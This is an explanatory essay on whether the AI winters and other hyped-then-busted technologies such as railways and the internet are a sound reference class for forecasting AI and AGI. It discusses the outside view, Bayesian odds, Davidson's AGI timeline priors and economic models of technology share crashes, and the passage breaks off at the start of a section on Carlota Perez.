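# Hype Busts Followed by Transformative Technologies as a Reference Class for AI

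## AI's past busts and the argument over them

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of its own in 1956. Since then, hype, meaning public claims well beyond what a technology can do or earn at the time, has twice given way to disappointment. Researchers call the periods that followed, when money and interest fell away, AI winters. They are usually dated to the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s. A third and much larger boom began in the 2010s and sped up after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

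Several leaders of the current AI boom expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the term misleading because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Some critics take AI's earlier disappointments as a reason to doubt that AGI is near, or that it poses the dangers people warn of. Others answer that promoters also oversold railways and the internet, and investors lost fortunes on both, but both then changed the world.

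### Three booms

Early AI researchers made very large promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be mostly solved within a generation. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reread the original texts and found that the hype was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's much-quoted 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years comes from a passage in which people keep plenty of jobs because they retain a comparative advantage in them. Minsky denied making the forecast *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970,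 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

Governments cut AI funding piecemeal. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the whole field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) attributed much of the disappointment in AI to the "combinatorial explosion": as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster and soon exceeds what any computer can handle. The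 British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military use.

Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known example was XCON, which turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into instructions for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. By 1985 investment in expert systems was around $1 billion a year, according to Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*. At a conference panel in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and might end in what some colleagues already called an "AI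 Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. The AI winter arrived within a few years. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes companies that bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff doing that work by 1989. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and specialised AI workstations lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines. The promise that failed this time was fairly narrow. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the 1980s was mainly about commercially useful programs for single tasks, and the collection of forecasts he examines has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

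Unlike expert systems, which follow rules that people write, the neural networks behind the present boom learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Researchers revived neural networks during the winter, mostly under the name of machine learning, as Haigh recounts in another column for Communications of the ACM. Deep learning, which stacks these units in many layers, brought a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012. In 2017, researchers at Google proposed the transformer, the network design behind large language models such as those that run ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the older AI was based mostly in universities, relied on government money and rarely left the laboratory, while the newer kind is funded by investors and widely used on the platforms of the big technology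 companies. Investment is also on a different scale, and corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, according to the Stanford AI Index figure that Senator quotes. Investors have recently grown uneasy. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI.

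### The sceptic's inference and the reply

Many people draw a lesson from this record without setting out the steps. Written as an argument, it goes:

1. Researchers and companies oversold AI in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s, and the results fell far short of the promises.
2. Researchers and companies are selling AI in the same way now.
3. So we should discount what they now claim for it, including the claims that AGI is near and that it could be dangerous.

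The inference is at least as old as the first winter. In 1972, scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines cleverer than people by 2000. Lighthill advised checking past predictions against performance before believing new ones. Haigh makes the same comparison half a century later, setting Simon's 1960 forecasts beside those of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who as of 2024 expected AGI in four or five years, and of Elon Musk, who expected it in one or two. The usual evidence for the second premise is commercial. Smith (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that AI companies were raising huge sums on their potential to transform the economy, much as internet companies had in the late 1990s.

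Haigh is also skeptical of warnings about AI. In 2023 hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers in the industry, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Haigh treats this as "critihype", the science-studies scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts hype as true and so spreads it. On this view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also promoting it as powerful.

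"Discount" in the conclusion can mean a lot or very little. One sceptic might add ten years to a forecast, another might dismiss AGI altogether, and a third might discount only the expected profits.

The reply can take the same form:

1. Promoters oversold railways and the internet too, and many investors lost their money.
2. Both technologies went on to change whole economies.
3. So neither the overselling of AI nor a crash in AI shares would show that AI will not matter.

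Some of the best-known people to make this reply have AI to sell. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that investors were overexcited, and that bubbles form around "a kernel of truth", as one did around the internet (Fortune, 2025). He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time (Semafor, *OpenAI's Sam Altman points to AI 'bubble'*, 2025). That October, Fortune (2025) reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, also agreed that AI was in a bubble and was even more hopeful about what would come of it. Stringham, who helps mid-sized companies use AI, compares asking whether AI is overvalued today to asking the same about the internet in 1996, when some parts of it were wildly overpriced and others underpriced.

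Strictly, the reply shows only that the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. AI could still fail for reasons of its own. Altman goes further and forecasts a large net gain for the economy, a claim that needs its own support.

### Two groups of past cases

Sceptics compare AI with one group of past cases and optimists with another. Forecasters call such a group a reference class.

The first contains hyped technologies that failed. Expert systems are the obvious example. In *We Have Been Here Before*, the blogger davidwsilva groups them with fusion energy, virtual reality and the semantic web (a plan to make web pages machine-readable), and sees the same pattern in all four.

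The second class consists of hyped technologies that delivered, but later than promised. Besides railways and the internet, people often name electricity, which Shackell (2025) compares with AI because its American boom in the 1920s also involved a speculative bubble and a crash. Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, describes this class.

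Two terms for technologies in this reference class are easy to confuse. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. A transformative technology is one that changed output or daily life across a whole economy, by whatever route. Calling a system AGI is a stronger claim than applying either term. The internet transformed economies without being able to do a lawyer's or a chemist's thinking, so AI could also be transformative without ever becoming AGI.

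Senator describes three ways a boom can end, two of which match the two classes. In "disillusionment", the expectations prove false and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world; Senator's example is the internet. The third, "realism", doesn't clearly fit either class. The boom deflates slowly, after which people know what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems.

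The best-known picture of the process is the hype cycle, a diagram from the consultancy Gartner. Expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gently to a plateau of ordinary productive use. Because the curve ends in productive use, it describes the second class. Expert systems, as a business, never reached that plateau. Users of the diagram also disagree on where AI stands. Senator places generative AI, which produces text and images, just short of the peak, while Stringham objects to giving AI a single position because it powers many tools at different stages.

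A technology classed as a failure can also succeed later. In 1983 a leading AI textbook by Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, on the ground that none had met with any success. A reader at the time would have classed neural networks as a failure, but they are now the basis of the AI boom.

### Kinds of bust

A bust is a sharp fall after hype, but people use the word for falls in different things. Nerlich (2025) notes in *AI winter and AI bubble* that when talk of an AI bubble spread in 2025, some observers asked whether the bubble was in the technology or in the markets. The distinction matters because a fall in one can happen without a fall in the other.

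The simplest kind of bust is a fall in share prices that ends a bubble, which is a rise in asset prices beyond what later earnings justify. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) lists the British bicycle makers of the 1890s among past busts. The bicycle itself worked, and people kept riding it. Fund managers who worry about overinvestment in AI mostly have this kind of bust in mind, and it could ruin many of them without showing anything about what AI can do.

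Funding and interest can collapse too, as they did for AI at the end of the 1980s. By 2010, mentions of AI in Google's collection of English text had dropped to less than a third of their peak. Yet much of the technology stayed in use under other names. Senator notes that database systems such as Oracle's absorbed the rule-based methods of expert systems. At an event the Computer History Museum recorded in *Is Today's AI Boom Different?*, the curator Marc Weber recalled that the busts had made the term "AI" toxic while companies were still using the technology.

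A project can also fail to do what its developers promised without losing all its backing. In the 1980s the researcher Doug Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge for a program called Cyc. He estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work, it would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. That never happened, but a private company took over the project in 1994 and has kept it going, and Cyc has grown to 30 million rules.

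The first AI winter shows how far these measures can diverge within a decade. By the mid-1970s, Simon's central promises had plainly failed and the famous laboratories were under financial pressure, but interest in the field was growing. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the main American society for AI researchers, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Haigh concludes that the winter of the 1970s was largely a misfortune of a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. AI shares did not crash, because there was almost no AI industry at the time.

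## How a reference class supports a forecast

Both sides in the argument over AI's past busts use a reference class to make their forecasts. Psychologists have good evidence that people use this method too little when they plan. But it works best with many similar cases, and the argument over AI usually rests on two or three rather different ones.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take to finish, and most estimates were around two years. As Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven more years.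 He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years, but had not connected it to the team's project. The team took eight more years to finish the book, which was never used.

The team had based its forecast on a list of chapters and the time the first two had taken. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called this the inside view. The outside view sets aside most of the detail and starts from the base rate, the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts because it ties people's predictions to their plans. Any one obstacle, such as an illness or a dispute with officials, is unlikely to delay a particular plan, but so many are possible that at least one usually does.

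*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the Pentagon's research agency, sets out a way to combine an intuitive guess about a case with the record of similar cases. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates how outcomes vary within it, guesses the outcome of the case at hand, judges how reliable such guesses are, and moves the guess towards the class average to match. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the editor could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, that converts to a score of 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps 60% of the gap between the guess and the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no foresight should predict 4,000 for every book.

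A forecaster can take the outside view and still use what they know about AI. Someone who has studied current systems and is impressed by them can give that impression some weight, in proportion to how well people with similar impressions have predicted in the past.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had not tested their procedure systematically. They also thought some questions, such as when doctors would find an effective cure for leukaemia, had almost no useful past data. Forecasting the date of AGI looks much more like that than like forecasting the sales of a novel. Kahneman also calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and recommends the outside view only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

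### One case, many classes

Choosing a reference class is hard because every case belongs to many classes, and each may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and associate it with Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability in terms of frequencies. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also arises under other definitions of probability. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of forecasting sales of a new novel, which could be grouped with the author's other books, books on the same topic, or all hardback novels. The widest class has the best statistics, but its members may have little in common with the new book. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one may sell better or worse than any of them.

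*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, such as insurers, but can't solve it for an individual case. AI is an individual case. It is a computing technology, an investment boom, a candidate for general-purpose technology and a long-standing scientific ambition, and no statistical test will identify the right description.

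The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes three ways to classify the idea that an AI might improve itself and set off an intelligence explosion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated from them to an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which very little went on as before. Whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to name a class that fits it afterwards.

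Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems such as student homework. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days early but finished each only a day or two early, the next will probably also be a day or two early. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The old cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, much the same causes produce each result, and nobody has picked the cases to make a point. None of this holds when self-improving AI is compared with the invention of farming, so he prefers to reason about causes there and accept vague conclusions.

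Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He sees the outside and inside views as two ends of a scale, which runs from classifying cases by surface features that have proved useful before to relying on long chains of inference about hidden workings. Yudkowsky's argument depends on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know how well forecasts based on those had done. His request is fair, because arguments about causes can also be wrong, and it is hard to tell how often without a record.

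Part of the dispute is about the term "outside view." In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had begun to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and even distrusting ideas that sound weird. He roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, though all of them benefited from that method's good reputation. He wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using. A reviewer on the forum where he posted it thought this went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and nobody proposes dropping that word. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder version sensible but stood by his own.

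Kokotajlo usefully distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, "railways and the internet" and a list of four failed technologies are both analogies. An analogy can show that an outcome is possible, but it can't supply a base rate.

Base rates can still be useful when a question fits several reference classes. Entrants in forecasting tournaments could choose among dozens of classes for almost any question, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the most accurate entrants, still advises starting from a base rate. But most of those questions concerned the next year or so, and entrants soon learned whether they had chosen well, which gave them a kind of practice that people forecasting AGI don't get.

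### What a bust does to the odds

Even with an agreed class, people often draw the wrong conclusion from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the mistake lies. It is simplest to write in odds, where a 20% chance is 1 to 4, or 0.25:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Here the evidence is a bust, and the hypotheses are that a technology is transformative and that it isn't.

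Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being transformative. Suppose also that 70% of transformative technologies go through a bust, as do 90% of other technologies. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78, so a bust lowers the odds that the technology is transformative from 0.25 to about 0.19, and the chance from 20% to about 16%. If only 35% of other technologies went through a bust, the ratio would be 2. A bust would then double the odds to 0.5 and raise the chance to about 33%.

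Counting cases gives the same answers. Of 100 such technologies, 20 are transformative, and 14 of those go bust. In the first version, 72 of the other 80 also go bust, so 14 of the 86 busts belong to transformative technologies. In the second version, only 28 of the other 80 go bust, so 14 of the 42 busts do.

In both versions, an optimist can truthfully say that most of the technologies that changed the world went bust first. But in one version a bust makes it less likely that a technology will change the world, and in the other it makes it more likely, because the effect also depends on how often technologies that don't change the world go bust. If both groups go bust at the same rate, a bust doesn't affect the forecast.

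If a bust raises the chance that a technology is transformative, avoiding one must lower it. In the second version, 6 transformative technologies and 52 others avoid a bust, so a technology that has avoided one has only about a 10% chance of being transformative.

Both rates have to refer to the same kind of bust. Failure to perform as promised is presumably rarer among technologies that go on to transform an economy than among the rest, so it should lower the odds of transformation more than a fall in share prices does. The AI winters lie between the two, because funders left partly because programs failed and partly for other reasons.

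Hype works the same way. If promoters oversell nearly every new technology, good or bad, the likelihood ratio for hype is close to 1. Hype is then weak evidence for either side, whether sceptics point out that companies are overselling AI or optimists point out that companies oversold the internet.

### Cases chosen for their endings

Estimating the two rates for real technologies requires a list drawn up without regard to how the technologies turned out. People cite railways and the internet, however, because those technologies changed the world. Choosing cases by how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and it makes that ending look more common than it is. Every technology in a group chosen this way changed the world, whether or not it went bust along the way. The group can therefore help estimate only one of the two rates, how often transformative technologies go bust, and two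 cases are weak evidence even for that.

Sceptics who list expert systems, fusion energy, virtual reality and the semantic web make the same error in reverse. They chose each item because it had disappointed, so the list can only help show how often disappointing technologies had been hyped, not how often hyped technologies disappoint. It may also be too early to call some of these technologies disappointments. A similar list made in 1983 would have included neural networks.

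Neural networks also make it hard to decide what counts as one case. If the whole field of AI is one case, it has been through two winters and isn't over. Its outcome is what people are trying to forecast, so it can't be counted as a failure. If each method sold as AI is a case, there are several: the machine translation of the 1950s and 1960s, expert systems, Cyc's hand-written store of everyday knowledge, and neural networks. Most of these disappointed. But a sceptic who uses that record as a base rate for today's systems has to explain why programs that followed hand-written rules should be a guide to programs that learn from examples.

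A third option is to count promises. Simon, Good and Minsky all made forecasts with twentieth-century deadlines, and all of those forecasts failed. Promises are probably the best unit for the sceptics, because the claim they doubt today, that AGI will arrive within a few years, is a promise of the same type. But the failed forecasts are evidence about how far to trust the forecasters, and only indirect evidence about the machines.

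Optimists have to choose a unit too. They can count the internet as one technology that succeeded or as thousands of companies, many of which failed. Investors should care about how many companies failed, but someone wondering whether the technology will matter should count the internet as a single success.

### The coffeepocalypse argument

Some people who dismiss the dangers of AI use an even smaller reference class, a single past fear that proved unfounded. In a 2024 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander discussed an example he called the coffeepocalypse, the argument that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will too. Alexander's usual answer to such arguments is that other fears came true, and nothing in the argument shows that AI is more like coffee than like the things people were right to fear. He was puzzled that intelligent people kept making the argument,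 and he tried to find an interpretation that made it work.

It might be shorthand for a general rule, perhaps that most technologies don't go wrong. But the same people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The rule might instead be that prophecies of doom always fail. Alexander answers that many of the failed prophecies predicted mass death rather than the end of the world, and that mass death has happened often enough, as in the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic.

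Alexander then considers the argument as an existence proof. One mistaken fear proves that fears can be mistaken, but this refutes only people who are completely certain that AI is dangerous, and hardly anybody is. He noticed that his own side argues this way too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but not that they are wrong about superintelligent AI. The reply that railways and the internet were also oversold is an existence proof too.

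On another reading, the coffee story is meant to trigger a rule of thumb by reminding people of other panics that came to nothing. Alexander points out that people could just as easily recall dangers that earlier generations underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The rule is useful only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and the people who invoke it don't show this. He concedes that almost nobody meets this standard, and that insisting on it would rule out more than 90% of discussion.

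The last possibility he considers is that the coffee story is one small piece of evidence among many. Someone who argues that Russia will win its war in Ukraine may mention its good tanks without supposing that they settle the matter. How much the tanks should count depends on how the speaker came to mention them. Someone looking for facts in Russia's favour was bound to find one, so that fact is almost no evidence. A fact picked at random would be slightly stronger evidence. This is another case of selection on the outcome. There have been many false alarms and many real dangers, so a determined speaker could find an example of either, whatever the truth about AI.

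A stronger defence of the heuristic is that people may issue warnings for reasons unrelated to the danger. If they predict disaster about equally often whether or not there is any danger, the likelihood ratio for a warning is close to 1, and hearing one should change a forecast very little. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay that the magazine Palladium published in April 2026, describes a history consistent with this. Since the First World War the public has expected civilisation to end through bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. When one mechanism lost credibility, another took its place, as when nuclear winter replaced fallout. The essay infers that the demand for such stories has a source independent of any particular threat. AI adds a commercial motive if the critics who speak of "critihype" are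 right that warnings help to sell the product.

This argument is reasonable, but it supports less than people usually want it to. A likelihood ratio of 1 does not change a probability, so the argument removes one reason for worry without adding a reason for confidence. Any other evidence of danger counts as much as before. Palladium grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs a separate assessment.

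The list itself also has problems. Some disasters were averted because people heeded the warnings. Governments made industry clean up its waste, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Other warnings were partly right. The politicians who said in the 1930s that bombers would wipe out civilisation were wrong, but the war they dreaded came and, by Palladium's estimate, killed around 7% of Europe's people. Global warming appears on both Palladium's list of false apocalypses and Alexander's list of dangers that people ignored for too long. Both can be right, because the first list refers to the forecast of an uninhabitable planet and the second to the forecast of serious harm. Finally, a list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failed ones, however dangerous the world is, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

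### An estimate for AGI from several classes

One way to deal with rival reference classes is to make a forecast from each of several and see how much the forecasts differ. Davidson did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asked how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

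The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a classic rule for forecasting from a track record. If the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, and you know nothing else, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). AGI had not appeared in any of the 64 years up to 2020, so by this rule the chance that it would not appear in the next year was 65/66. The chance that it would appear was therefore 1 in 66 for that year, and about 20% over the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

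Davidson rejects this figure because of what the same rule would have implied in 1956: a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, and 91% within ten years. Simon and Minsky were cautious by comparison. Even the 91% depends on an arbitrary choice, since counting in months instead of years turns it into 99%. He therefore replaces Laplace's rule with a more general one:

E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

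E(p) is the estimated chance of success in the coming year. N now describes how hard the task looked at the start, when the estimated chance of success in the first year was 1/N, and n is the number of failed years since then. The more firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate, the larger v is and the less each failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

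Davidson's preferred starting annual chance of AGI is 1 in 300, with v equal to 1. After 64 years without AGI, it falls by less than a fifth, to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Under Laplace's rule, the same 64 years cut the annual chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. Past failure is therefore much weaker evidence against a forecast that AGI would take centuries than against one that it would come quickly. This weakens the sceptic's inference from AI's history. Davidson finds that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, though the broken promises are a good reason to distrust the people who made them. In his model, a forecaster who puts the chance below about 5% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

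The starting chance matters most, and this is where the reference classes come in. Davidson used four.

| Reference class | What it implies for the chance of AGI in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most informative |
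| Technologies with a potentially transformative effect that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The reasoning differs from row to row. For the first class, Davidson lists 11 achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because he picked successes, he lowers his cautious estimate. The second class guards against implausibly high estimates. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies, and nobody expects even one to arrive within a decade, the chance for each must be small. The third sets a ceiling, because AGI can't be more likely than transformative developments in general. The class of mathematical conjectures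 has the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. The forecast depends heavily on this choice. A starting chance of 1 in 50 gives a forecast of 12% by 2036, while 1 in 3,000 gives about 0.5%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model from the research group Epoch AI, also stresses that the choice of classes is subjective and very strongly affects the conclusions.

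Davidson also measured effort by researchers' work and by computing power, not just by years. The number of researchers and the computing power behind the largest systems were both growing fast, so a single year could contain many more attempts than a year in the 1960s. Counting researchers' work raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. He then combined the three measures and gave 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% for plausible inputs, and a 20% chance by 2100.

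These figures date from March 2021, before ChatGPT, and the model leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson thought at the time that this omission made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Someone who starts from the same 8% today also has more than five years of rapid progress to account for. The figures are best used as a starting point, much as a publisher starts from average sales before reading a manuscript. Even so, an 8% chance within sixteen years is too high to dismiss AGI based on the historical record alone.

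### From the internet to AGI

Railways and the internet have little influence on Davidson's estimate. He assumes that only two developments in history have transformed work and society, a much stricter standard than people use when they call the internet transformative. He adds that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

If many oversold technologies went on to change whole economies on the scale of the internet, that would be a reason to expect the same of AI, but not to expect AGI, because none of those technologies led to it. Someone could fully accept the optimist's reply and still think AGI is a century away.

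The reference class contains no precedent for human extinction. The internet brought fraud and new forms of crime, and railways killed passengers and workers, but neither threatened the survival of the species. People who believe that AI might do so therefore have to argue from what AI systems could do and how well their makers could control them. For the same reason, the history of railways can't support the conclusion that the risk is negligible.

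Kahneman and Tversky recognized that a forecast that stays close to the class average will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything in the class. They accepted this limitation because a forecaster who tries to spot the rare exceptions will also predict many that never happen. Their reasoning justifies starting with a low probability for an unprecedented event and asking for strong evidence before raising it, but it doesn't justify keeping the probability low once such evidence arrives.

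## Economic theories of why useful technologies crash

Economists have several explanations of how shares in a useful technology can crash, only some of which depend on investors being foolish. Each gives optimists a reason to think that a crash in AI shares might mean little for AI itself. But if a theory implies that every hyped technology crashes, then a crash is equally likely whether or not the technology proves transformative (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the theory doesn't help distinguish technologies like the internet from ones like expert systems.

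### Risk that spreads to the whole economy

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains booms and crashes without the usual assumption that investors are irrational. In its mathematical model, nobody ever expects prices to fall, yet shares in a successful new technology still tend to rise steeply and then crash. The paper won a prize from FARFE, a foundation for research in financial economics, and FARFE's *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* suggests that the same pattern may be emerging in AI shares.

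The model has a large old economy, which uses existing technology, and a tiny new economy, which tries out an invention. Nobody knows how much more or less productive the invention is than the existing technology, and the best guess at the start is that there is no difference. Adopting it everywhere would be irreversible and, in the main simulations, would cost 10% of the economy's capital. So investors watch the new firms for eight years, then adopt the invention if its expected advantage exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when switching costs more, when more uncertainty remains, or when people dislike risk more.

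At first, uncertainty raises the price of the new firms' shares, because growth compounds. Suppose $100 will grow for twenty years at either 0% or 10% a year, with equal chances. It ends up as either $100 or $673, an average of $386. If it were sure to grow at 5% a year, it would reach only $265. Investors can mostly ignore the risk at this stage, since the new firms are a tiny part of their wealth.

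Good news about the invention then raises the profits investors expect, which pushes the new shares up. It also makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the invention. If the invention proved worse than expected, the new shares would lose value just as people were losing money on everything else. Investors will hold such shares only at a lower price, so they apply a higher discount rate to future earnings. For example, a share that will pay $100 in ten years is worth $61 today at a discount rate of 5%. If good news raises the expected payment to $130 but also raises the discount rate to 10%, the price falls to $50.

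The change appears in the formula for the price of the new shares relative to the firms' capital. In this formula, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the invention's advantage, and A is a positive number that depends on how many years are left. If the economy doesn't adopt the invention, the logarithm of the price ratio includes the term ½A²σ², so more uncertainty raises the price. If the economy does adopt it, the term becomes ½A²σ²(1 − 2γ), where γ measures how much people dislike risk. Pástor and Veronesi set γ at 4, which makes the bracket −7, so more uncertainty lowers the price.

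In the model, expected profits usually affect prices more early on and the discount rate affects them more later, so prices rise and then fall. Investors can't profit from this pattern because they don't know in advance whether a technology will be widely adopted, and a new invention has only about a 2% chance of that. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories. In those that ended in adoption, the chance of adoption had to climb from 2% to certainty, so investors received a run of surprises that first raised prices and then lowered them. Prices took an average of five years to fall from peak to bottom. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned the returns they had expected. The crash is a regular pattern only in a sample chosen in hindsight for wide adoption.

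Some evidence from whole stock markets also suggests that crashes are hard to foresee. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann examined markets around the world from the start of the twentieth century and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times.

Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on American railways before the Civil War and on the internet. For each technology, they measured the beta of its shares, which is how strongly they move with the rest of the market. If shares have a beta of 2, they tend to fall by 2% when other shares fall by 1%. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to about 1.8 in 1856, and that of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index rose from 1 to 2 between 1997 and 2002. Both increases fit the idea that a risk to a few firms was becoming a risk to everyone. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58% and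 other shares by 34%.

This support is weaker than it looks. Pástor and Veronesi date the wide adoption of railways to about 1857 and of the internet to 2002 partly from share prices, whose behaviour they are trying to explain. The estimates of the railway beta are imprecise, and a banking panic contributed to the 1857 fall in prices, although prices had started to drop before it. The model also can't explain overbuilding, because its investors put only a negligible amount into the new technology before they adopt it. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational behaviour may be part of the explanation.

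For inventions that are never widely adopted, the average share price in the simulations drifts down slightly, with no boom or crash. Taken literally, this result would make a boom and crash strong evidence that a technology will be transformative. But the average can hide individual simulations in which hopes rose and then faded, and the model assumes that no investors bid up something useless.

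The model is more helpful for telling one kind of crash from another. If AI shares fell for the reason Pástor and Veronesi describe, the fall would come while AI use was spreading and news about its productivity was good, and the shares would move more and more closely with the rest of the market. If the shares fell because AI had disappointed, the news about productivity would be bad.

### Installation and deployment

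The economist Carlota Perez thinks investors do act irrationally, and that this is part of how economies absorb new technology. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez 2009) describes five technological revolutions since 1771, each a cluster of related technologies that takes fifty to sixty years to spread fully.

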